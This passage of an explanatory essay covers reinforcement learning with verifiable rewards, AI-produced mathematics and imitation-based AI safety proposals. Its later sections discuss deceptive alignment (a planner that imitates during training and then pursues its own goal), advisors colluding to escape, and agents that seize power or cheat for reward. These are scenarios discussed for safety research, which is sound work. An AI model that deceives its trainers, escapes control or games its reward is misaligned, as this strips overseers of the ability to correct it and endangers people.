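The trend also doesn't show that training on AI outputs made the models converge. Providers may use the same human data and similar training methods, or train on each other's models. Patel and colleagues also collected only one response per model to each prompt, and they say that later work should control for things like length. Still, the models seem to share influences, and the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that each develops its own style, as Clara did.

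### Taste, an audience and a world to look at

Clara uses her taste to choose which accidents to keep. For a model, a checker or a second model that predicts human ratings makes this choice. A fixed checker's standards stay the same, while Clara may come to dislike what she admired ten years ago. If the model judges its own work, its standards can change too, but they may shift to accept its mistakes. When a model trains on everything it produces, only the sampling settings and what the network learns easily take the place of taste.

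The artist's audience buys some pictures and ignores others. Users give a model similar feedback when they rate answers or share images, and Gwern points out that people who post an AI's failures online are also labelling them for future models. But Roe and colleagues warn that users may consistently prefer flattery, optimism or warmth, and that repeated training on such preferences could make models increasingly flattering, optimistic or warm. A model trained only to please its raters has no independent standard for deciding that they are wrong, as an artist can with her buyers.

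Clara can also look out of the window. *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) showed why this matters in iterated learning. It objected to Griffiths and Kalish's assumption that a language carries no expectations about which events are common. Without that assumption, what learners see can affect which languages they find plausible, and the chain no longer has to converge on the prior alone.

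In one experiment, people learned made-up words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades, and each person's answers became the next person's lessons. Some chains of 20 people saw a group of small squares and a group of large ones, and ended up with words that mostly divided the squares by size. Other chains saw a dark group and a light group, and their final words mostly divided the squares by shade. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the final words scored about 0.70 for the expected division and less than 0.08 for the other. There were only two chains of each kind, but nobody had filtered the answers, so the difference in the words must have come from the squares people saw.

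An image model can also learn from the world. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (Abrahamsen and Yao, 2023) trained a painting program only on photographs. One network chose brush strokes, and another tried to reconstruct the photograph from the painting. Because the program had a limited set of strokes, it couldn't copy the photograph dot by dot and had to find a simplified way of painting that kept enough information for the reconstruction. It developed a painting style without any human artwork in its training data.

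People still chose the brush and the test. They also had to reward the program for keeping some resemblance to the photograph, because otherwise it swapped light and dark about half the time. The program shows that a model can find a style its training data never demonstrated if it has a medium to work in and something outside its own output to represent, though Abrahamsen and Yao don't claim that it has an artist's sense of beauty. A related line of work, called *active divergence*, deliberately pushes generative models away from their training data. *Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium* (2026) belongs to this line of work and explores training networks without any data.

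A model that writes programs can run them, which gives it some contact with the world, much as Clara's window does for her. A model that writes essays and trains only on its own essays has no such contact unless people or other tools supply it. It might develop a style that none of its teachers would recognise, but it could not learn from that process whether its essays had become more accurate.

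## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Since 2024, AI companies have trained these models using automatic checks on their output. A model can run code it has written or send a proof to a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

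The usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. In RLVR, unlike in the filter-and-retrain loop, the model also learns from its wrong answers.

In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the weight of an answer depends on the other answers to the same problem. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (The full method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.) If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time.

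This training rewards correct answers rather than human ones, so the ceiling argument doesn't directly apply. AlphaGo Zero was similarly rewarded for winning rather than for imitating people, and it found an opening sequence that people didn't know. But AlphaGo Zero could try any legal move, whereas a language model is rewarded only for complete solutions that it writes. As in the filter-and-retrain loop, the reward by itself can't add a strategy that the model never uses.

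### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test whether RLVR adds strategies by comparing a trained model with its *base model*, the same network before RLVR. They give both models many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem therefore has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If the trained model solves the same problem on its first attempt, it may have learned only to choose a solution that the base model could already write.

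Suppose a test has 100 problems. The base model solves each of the first 50 in 30% of attempts and each of the other 50 in 2%. After training, it solves each of the first 50 in 80% of attempts and each of 25 of the others in 40%, but it never solves the remaining 25.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | Trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 8 | 55% | 75% |
| 64 | 86% | 75% |
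| 256 | 99.7% | 75% |

The trained model is three times as good with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 35.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in real models. Its mathematics experiments compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. Both versions got the same prompts, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. On all six mathematics tests, the trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one of these tests, Minerva, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

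The range of problems the model could solve also narrowed during training. It solved more problems when given one attempt (pass@1), but fewer when given 256 (pass@256). Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that this limited what the trained models could solve.

In these experiments, by contrast, models trained on a stronger model's answers could go beyond their own base model. These imitators picked up new ways of reasoning, while the models trained by reinforcement learning didn't. This makes sense because a stronger model's answers contain strategies, which a reward of 1 or 0 does not provide.

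Wu, Xuan and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that RLVR can't reinforce a solution that the base model has no chance of producing. In practice, it also can't reinforce solutions too rare to turn up during training. In their experiments, trained models sometimes gained solutions that had been out of practical reach, but usually lost more solutions than they gained.

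### Problems that the base model never solved

Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most such experiments stop training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. Where the starting model was already strong, as on some of the mathematics tests, training did little or nothing to widen the range of problems it could solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) contrasts this result with that of Yue and colleagues, because prolonged training kept the trained model ahead of the starting model.

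Another 2025 experiment tested whether a model can build new skills from old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so that no model could have seen them before. A model first learned each function separately. It then practised applying two in a row, with a reward for the right final string. Afterwards it could handle longer sequences of functions than any it had practised. Supervised training on correct answers to the same two-step problems didn't have this effect.

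This is recombination, since the model already knew every function, and it is what Abreu and colleagues' models mostly failed to do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that such gains come from overcoming a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that errors compound over a long solution. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 56 million attempts, so no practical pass@k test would record a success. If training on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 7.7% of attempts. Training can therefore bring long solutions within practical reach even when the model could already perform every step.

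*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (mid-2026) tracks individual problems instead of comparing totals. It takes the problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests them after each round of ordinary RLVR. A fair number became solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. But the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains.

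Part of that gain could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. With another 256 attempts, the same model would have a 40% chance of solving it, so some problems counted as unsolvable would be solved without any training. A second experiment in the paper doesn't have this weakness. It restricted training updates to problems the model had failed in all of eight attempts, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks as a whole.

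*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model can no longer solve after training tend to be ones the base model solved only occasionally. Training can eliminate the rare approach that worked. A method that protected such problems did better than ordinary RLVR, mostly because it avoided losing them. The evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. The paper suggests that training should handle preserving rare approaches, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones separately, since a single reward for correct answers works well only for strengthening reliable approaches.

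So the 2025 results conflict less than they seemed to. A model's total pass@256 can fall even if it learns to solve problems it never could before, as long as it loses more problems than it gains. Whether it gains more than it loses seems to depend on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems in a planned order can take a model beyond its base model. But *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (October 2026) still cites papers that describe reinforcement learning as sharpening what the base model does. Results from the small open models in these experiments also may not hold for the largest models.

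### What pass@k can't show

With enough attempts, a model can be right by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the answer within 256 tries and a 64% chance within 1,024. A model that can rule out most of the numbers needs far fewer tries.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these in a set of school problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound piece of working. On the AIME the figure was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. So guessing doesn't explain the base models' success, though the AIME sample is tiny. They also found that base models overtook trained ones at writing programs, where a lucky guess is very unlikely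 to pass a full set of tests.

A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%, or of one in a billion. Researchers can take more samples, but at an astronomically large k even random typing would produce a correct proof, so it makes sense here too to follow Li and Liu and limit sampling to a realistic amount.

Pass@k is a poor measure of discovery because it counts solved problems, not strategies. The score stays the same if a model learns a second, unfamiliar proof of a theorem it could already prove, but rises if the model solves a new problem by making fewer slips in a standard calculation. Someone who knows the field has to read the solution to find out whether the model has discovered a method.

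### Erdős problems under a fixed budget

A better test of discovery is a problem that nobody has solved, but claims to have solved one need care. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, had missed. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

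In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a test that makes this mistake much less likely. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered important and difficult, about a tenth of those still open on his site. A model has to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It can use an offline library of mathematics papers but has no internet access.

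A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
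| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These figures are somewhat like pass@k with a very strict checker. Astra solved two of the problems every time it tried, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Yet 172 attempts at the other problems produced no proof, so a model can evidently be reliable on one unsolved problem and fail repeatedly on another. The whole effort cost more than $220,000. The low score also reflects the extra work of writing proofs in Lean. An earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and 1.2 million lines of code.

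Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems on the list by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

None of the five models in the benchmark run was a base model, so the scores don't measure what reinforcement learning contributed. Astra also worked for about 15 hours on each of its two benchmark solutions, using tools to run code and check proofs. Some of what it found may have come from that search rather than from its training, just as AlphaGo's search found moves that its network alone would have missed.

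### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced its October release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and most of it came from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published nothing on roughly nine in ten of them. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching.

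Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have complete Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

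A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in the code, so some doubt can remain. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

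It is harder to judge whether the methods are new, partly because some manuscripts are so badly written. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. In 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture made his own work easier, but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

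Henry Yuen is well placed to judge OpenAI's proof because he proved part of the theorem, which concerns quantum games, in 2016 and had hoped to return to the rest. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his strategy. He thinks specialists in two other fields probably already know the techniques between them, so the proof is a recombination, but of a kind that Yuen hadn't managed in ten years.

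The best-known result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a human would get an instant Fields Medal for it. However, Leech and colleagues quote an assessment that called its originality "nothing much". The manuscript describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

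A few results look more like a new approach. To settle a question about which equations have solutions in fractions, mathematicians had long tried to define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain type of formula. The model's argument avoids this, but it depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed as of mid-October. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days. The branch already existed, but the connection was new and useful to others, which is most of what mathematicians usually mean by a discovery.

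OpenAI has released prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model had on the others. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures too. A list of the problems it couldn't solve might show whether it fails when known methods aren't enough.

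### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis developed with Claude, the company's model. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean code runs to about 17 million lines, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The check covered both the statement and the proof. According to Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Sutherland also ran the code himself and knew of at least three other successful checks. Correctness is therefore much less of a concern than it was for the October manuscripts, although no one yet fully understands the argument.

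The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he found a chain of transformations to replace it, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he isn't yet an expert in those parts.

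Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. She is right about that, but people had those structures for decades and didn't find the proof. Claude and Alpöge together therefore went beyond what the people they learned from had done with them. Alpöge chose the direction, so it is unclear how much Claude could have done without him. Epoch AI's much less famous problems provide better evidence of discovery by a model alone, because no mathematician steered the attempts.

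### Learning from text or from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, think progress depends on moving away from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that new theorems and technologies lie beyond what people already understand, so existing human data can't contain them. Imitation can reach human competence at many tasks, but to go further, a system has to act and learn from the results.

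They illustrate this with a thought experiment. An AI trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. One trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics and had no reason to arrive at quantum mechanics. To overturn a false belief that all its teachers share, an AI would need to make predictions, test them and notice that they fail.

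Silver and Sutton apply the same argument to rewards. If a human judge scores a plan before anyone carries it out, the AI can't learn a better strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards that come from the environment, such as an exam result or a measurement. RLVR on mathematics already uses this kind of reward, and they mention DeepMind's AlphaProof with approval. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

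Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that without a goal they have no standard by which one response is better than another. He doubted Patel's suggestion that human text could give a model a good start for learning from experience. He expected researchers who began from human knowledge to become locked into it, and systems that learn purely from experience to overtake theirs.

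Patel answered in a later essay that imitation and reinforcement learning aren't really opposed. A model with no knowledge of mathematics would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would learn nothing from a reward for correct proofs. Imitation makes it good enough that some attempts succeed. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has prepared its brain, and he regards training on text as a crude substitute for that preparation.

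The GRPO arithmetic supports Patel, since a group of answers that all fail produces no learning. The mathematical results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with Sutton's pessimism about starting from text, because the models behind them began by predicting human writing, and the proofs that experts have been able to assess draw heavily on human methods. The results don't contradict Sutton and Silver's narrower joint claim, because none of these systems relied on text alone. They also had rewards in training, checkers while they worked or, in Alpöge's case, an idea from a mathematician.

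Their claim is harder to test in the sciences, where results take longer to check, as Dearnaley noted. If an AI proposes a new drug and its reward depends on what experts think of the proposal, humans are again judging its work. Silver and Sutton propose letting AI systems run for months or years and learn from slower signals in the world. Results in mathematics can't show whether that works, because a proof is already correct or incorrect when it is written.

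## Safety proposals that keep an AI close to human behaviour

Silver and Sutton want AI to move beyond human data, but some safety researchers would prefer it to stay close to human behaviour, because a system that does only what people do has human limits. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained by supervised learning to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction.

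Their basic argument is that an advanced imitator should be a good imitation of a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation.

The two-sided bound from the start supports only a weaker claim. If an imitator is at distance 0.02 from its teacher, its chance of causing a catastrophe can be up to 2 percentage points higher than the teacher's, which is far too much. So the imitator has to be right about certain very rare actions, and ordinary records of human behaviour include few situations in which anybody could have seized power. Nobody has ever been able to rule everyone, so we have no record of what people would do with that ability. This lack of evidence weakens the point about control more than the one about extinction. Cohen and Hutter's claim covers only extinction,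 and an imitation of a dictator might be a disaster even if it kept everyone alive.

One of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals relies on the imitation ceiling. Suppose a language model treats its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues the story to the point where the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of the author would describe the takeover only in general terms, and acting on that description wouldn't work. This reply depends on the ceiling. If further training had rewarded the model for plans that succeed, the story might contain one.

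Cohen and Hutter consider agents trained to plan over long periods as competently as possible much more dangerous than imitators, and they advise regulators to treat the two differently. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of today's leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a predictive model, so they don't clearly count as imitators. Even if pure imitation is safe, it doesn't follow that these models are.

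### Learning to plan before learning restraint

The strongest objection is probably the one machine learning researcher David Krueger raised in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a network that imitates them well should learn some kind of planning, but probably not exactly the human kind. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, while the network learns to plan with no time limit. An agent that plans this way has a reason to keep gathering resources and power, whatever its goal is in almost every case.

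Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He conceded that an imitator's mistakes might be fairly harmless, and that designers might be able to restrict the kinds of model that training can produce to exclude planners.

Cohen and Krueger discussed the objection in the comments on Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). Cohen first took it to be about human-like planning towards a slightly wrong goal, which he didn't think would be catastrophic. Krueger said he meant superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe because it lacks human limitations. Cohen replied that a Bayesian predictor would consider, for every possible goal, the hypothesis that the person is a superhuman planner pursuing it. But a superhuman planner would be taking over the world, and the person in the data isn't, so the predictor would immediately reject all these hypotheses.

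Suppose superhuman planning is simpler than human planning by 50 bits, so the predictor initially considers it 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as plausible. If each recorded action is ten times as likely under human planning, the predictor favours human planning after 16 actions. But actions that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change the odds, however many the predictor observes. The reply therefore works only if the two kinds of planner would behave differently in situations that the data covers.

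Krueger called this a very good argument but said he was imagining a neural network rather than a Bayesian predictor. Networks often seem to learn a general idea suddenly and add the exceptions later. A network might therefore learn planning in general before it learned that people plan with rules of thumb and many restrictions. He thought this could create "a dangerous window of time" between the two steps.

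Cohen and Hutter later considered whether a messy system might confuse human planning with optimal planning because the two are close together inside the network. They answer that training scores an explanation by how well it fits the data, so if a small edit would improve the explanation, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make it. They also find it odd to imagine an AI smart enough to take over the world but unable to tell human plans from optimal ones.

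This describes where training should end up, whereas Krueger's window concerns the period before training finishes. During behaviour cloning, however, nobody carries out the network's choices. The training algorithm only compares them with recorded actions and adjusts the parameters. A half-trained planner could do harm if someone released it too early, or if it later met a situation where training on the data had never corrected it.

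A planner inside the network could also do harm through *deceptive alignment*, which means imitating people during training so that the algorithm does not change it, then pursuing its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a planner would understand its situation, because it has never observed its choices affecting anything beyond the current computation. This argument is less convincing for language models, which can read about how companies train and release them. But Cohen and Hutter argue that prediction requires only knowledge of the outside world, not a model of how one's own choices affect it.

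Their other reply applies whatever the planner believes. During training, the planner's only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network predicts human behaviour. A part that approved everything would do this equally well. Since the planner's parameters could be more useful for improving the predictions, training should gradually remove the planner. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

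Krueger's objection is a good reason to be careful about releasing an imitator early or using it in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't show that a well-trained imitator would probably be catastrophic, but the replies to it don't rule that out for the networks people actually build. Wyeth, whose safety plan relies on imitation, writes in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that he suspects imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default.

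### Many fast copies

An AI with human limits can still be useful if it is easy to copy. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested putting a group of cheerful, cooperative people in a house with a computer, showing them text, pictures and videos, and recording what they type. A learning algorithm would find the policy that best explains their typing, and the developers would freeze that policy once they were satisfied with it. They could then run many copies at well above human speed. Cohen asked whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

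The extra capability comes from speed and numbers. A thousand copies of one person running at 100 times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year. This could far surpass what any human organisation achieves in that time, even if no copy has an idea that the original person couldn't have had. The copies would help most with problems that mainly require effort. They would do less well on problems that take decades of learning if, as Byrnes argues, a frozen imitator can't keep learning as a person does.

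The safety argument holds for each copy about as well as it holds for one imitator, but rare failures become common when there are many copies. If each copy does something dangerous on one working day in a million, a thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do something dangerous about every ten days, because together they complete 100,000 working days every day. The copies also share parameters, so a situation that makes one of them fail could make them all fail at once.

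Some commenters worried that people aren't safe in extreme circumstances, such as spending a century of subjective time inside a computer. Cohen argued that moderate errors in imitating people's values shouldn't be disastrous, because a copy would have to be extremely inaccurate not to care about human life at all. The people in charge would also control the copies' incentives, and he thought a copy would have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion against everyone's self-interest. These arguments are fairly reassuring about small, independent errors, but less so about an error that every copy shares.

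Another commenter argued that a dangerous AI trained on rewards might arrive before a safe imitator. The imitator needs an accurate model of human values and reasoning, with all their quirks, while an AI trained on rewards can be dangerous without one. Cohen replied that taking over the world would require a good model of how people think strategically, so the two might be about equally difficult to build. The commenter granted this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that the dangerous AI would still need only a rough idea of human values. Developers have trained reasoning models on rewards after a first stage of imitation, without waiting for perfect imitators.

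### Imitating a person who has AI assistants

Christiano's idea was to improve the teacher instead of running more copies of the same one. The AI imitates a person who has AI assistants, and the assistants can be earlier versions of the AI:

1. Train an AI to imitate a person working alone.
2. Give the person several copies of this AI as assistants, and record what the person does with their help.
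3. Train a new AI to imitate the person with assistants.
4. Replace the old assistants with copies of the new AI and repeat.

Repeatedly training a new AI to imitate a person assisted by copies of the previous AI resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, whose network imitated a stronger player made by combining that network with search. Here the extra capability comes from dividing up work. Suppose the person splits every problem into four parts and gives each part to a different assistant. After one round, the new AI does the work of five people. After two rounds it does the work of 21, and after five rounds, 1,365. In each round, the new AI can at best match the person working with the latest assistants, so this limit can rise as long as dividing the work helps.

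Some problems are hard to divide into parts. Splitting up an unfamiliar proof may require the insight the person lacks. Cohen also pointed out in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?* that a person with assistants tends to become a manager. The recordings would then contain no new examples of the smaller tasks, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager to read. He preferred a group of copies that could reorganise itself and would ask a real person whenever it expected to learn enough from the answer.

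The safety argument is weaker for people with AI assistants. The fact that no person has taken over the world is not evidence about what a person with a thousand AI assistants would do. The hope is that, at every step, each assistant does something a sensible person might do, and a person supervises the whole process. But errors can build up. If each of 1,365 contributions has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error that nobody notices, 74% of final answers depend on at least one such error. People can catch many errors by checking one another's work, but an error in values may be hard to notice if every assistant learned it from the previous round.

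### Wyeth's augmentation and distillation

Wyeth, who developed his plan with the researcher Abram Demski, thought repeated imitation of assisted people was too unstable, and tried to make the assistance itself safe. In the augmentation step, a human *principal* takes advice from an AI *advisor* that is only slightly smarter. In the distillation step, the developers record the pair's decisions and train a successor to imitate them. The successor becomes the next principal, with a slightly smarter advisor.

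The extra capability comes from the advisors, which some ordinary AI training method would produce. Nobody assumes that they share the principal's values, so a strict protocol would limit what they can say, and the principal could then expect no harm from following their advice. In the simplest version, the principal asks for a proof of a mathematical statement, and a computer checks the proof, deletes it, and reports only whether the check succeeded. Each question therefore gives the advisor at most one bit with which to influence anybody. Wyeth thought that an advisor would have to be much, much smarter than humans to do harm with a hundred such bits.

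That protocol seems quite safe, but it is useful only for questions with formal proofs. Wyeth hoped to extend it to practical advice but acknowledged that most of the mathematics remained to be done. Byrnes worried that all the advisors might have the same wrong goal and cooperate to escape. Wyeth thought this unlikely if they came from separate training runs. He has since come to doubt the plan because an advisor built from a language model may have done a huge amount of calculation during training. Limiting how long it can think during a conversation therefore doesn't reliably limit how clever its advice can be.

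Cohen and Hutter's argument can't establish that the successor is safe either, because a human with a superhuman advisor is not an ordinary human. The successor's safety depends almost entirely on the protocol, since a faithful imitator will learn to act on any harmful advice the protocol lets through.

Wyeth's newer plan, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, drops the advisors and tries to make a much better copy of one person by giving the learner measurements of the person's brain as well as a record of their actions. This responds to Yudkowsky's worry that a predictor may have to be smarter than the person it predicts. With enough information about the brain, prediction becomes easier, and simulating the person may become the best way to predict them. The trainers would give the learner older and older measurements as training went on, so that it couldn't just read off choices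 the brain had already made. Wyeth insists on starting from scratch instead of from a large language model, so that a failed copy isn't already much smarter than the person.

As in Cohen's plan, the extra capability comes from running the copy faster or for longer. The safety argument is strongest here, since the copy is supposed to be one particular person who cares what happens to the original. But Wyeth expects the copy to drift away from the original over time unless someone prevents it. He also expects this approach to fall behind large models trained on rewards by far more than a constant factor, so he thinks either other developers would have to pause or the copy would have to find safe ways to improve itself.

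### Kindness to ghosts

Further training to improve an AI that imitates humans can remove whatever made it safe. Byrnes gave an example from Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze and the player can sometimes eat them. Suppose an agent learns from people who are all very nice to the ghosts. If its developers then keep training it to maximise its score, it will rapidly stop being nice, because the score doesn't reward kindness.

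The example applies to reasoning models, which companies first train to imitate humans and then train on rewards. It wouldn't apply to Wyeth's proposed learning imitator, if anyone can build it, because the imitator's only objective would be to match a human.

The Diplomacy agents and the 2026 experiments by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues suggest that whether an AI stays human-like depends on the kind of further training it gets. Unconstrained self-play eroded human conventions, and repeated preference training exaggerated a model's traits. Those traits were artificial, though, so the second result is only indirect evidence about human restraint.

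The penalty that limited drift in Diplomacy could also protect the ghosts. Suppose people eat a ghost on 1% of their opportunities, and eating it is worth 200 points. If λ, the strength of the penalty, is 100 points per nat, the agent eats the ghost 7% of the time. This rises to 36% at λ = 50 and to more than 99% at λ = 20. The penalty protects the ghosts only if the designers set λ high enough relative to the points earned by eating them.

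### How much a limited departure can cost

A *quantilizer* limits the departure from human behaviour more strictly. It ranks the actions a person might take by their estimated score, then picks at random from the top part of the ranking, in proportion to how often the person would take each action. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% takes those actions 100 times as often as the person would and never takes the others. Any harmful action is therefore at most 100 times as likely as it would be from the person, even if the estimated scores are completely wrong.

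*Best-of-n* sampling is simpler. The system draws n actions from the human policy and takes the one with the highest score. By the same kind of reasoning, a harm can become at most n times as likely, because it has only n chances to appear. The KL divergence from the new policy to the human one is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from ranking every action by its score, with ranks u scaled between 0 and 1 so that a human action is equally likely to have any rank. The rank of the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

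The table below assumes that a person cheats once in 10,000 attempts and that cheating gets the highest score. The average rank is the percentage of the person's attempts that a typical choice would beat.

| Policy | Average rank | Most that any harm can multiply | KL divergence (nats) | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Best of 16 | 94% | 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| Best of 100 | 99% | 100 | 3.6 | 1% |
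| Quantilizer, top 1% | 99.5% | 100 | 4.6 | 1% |
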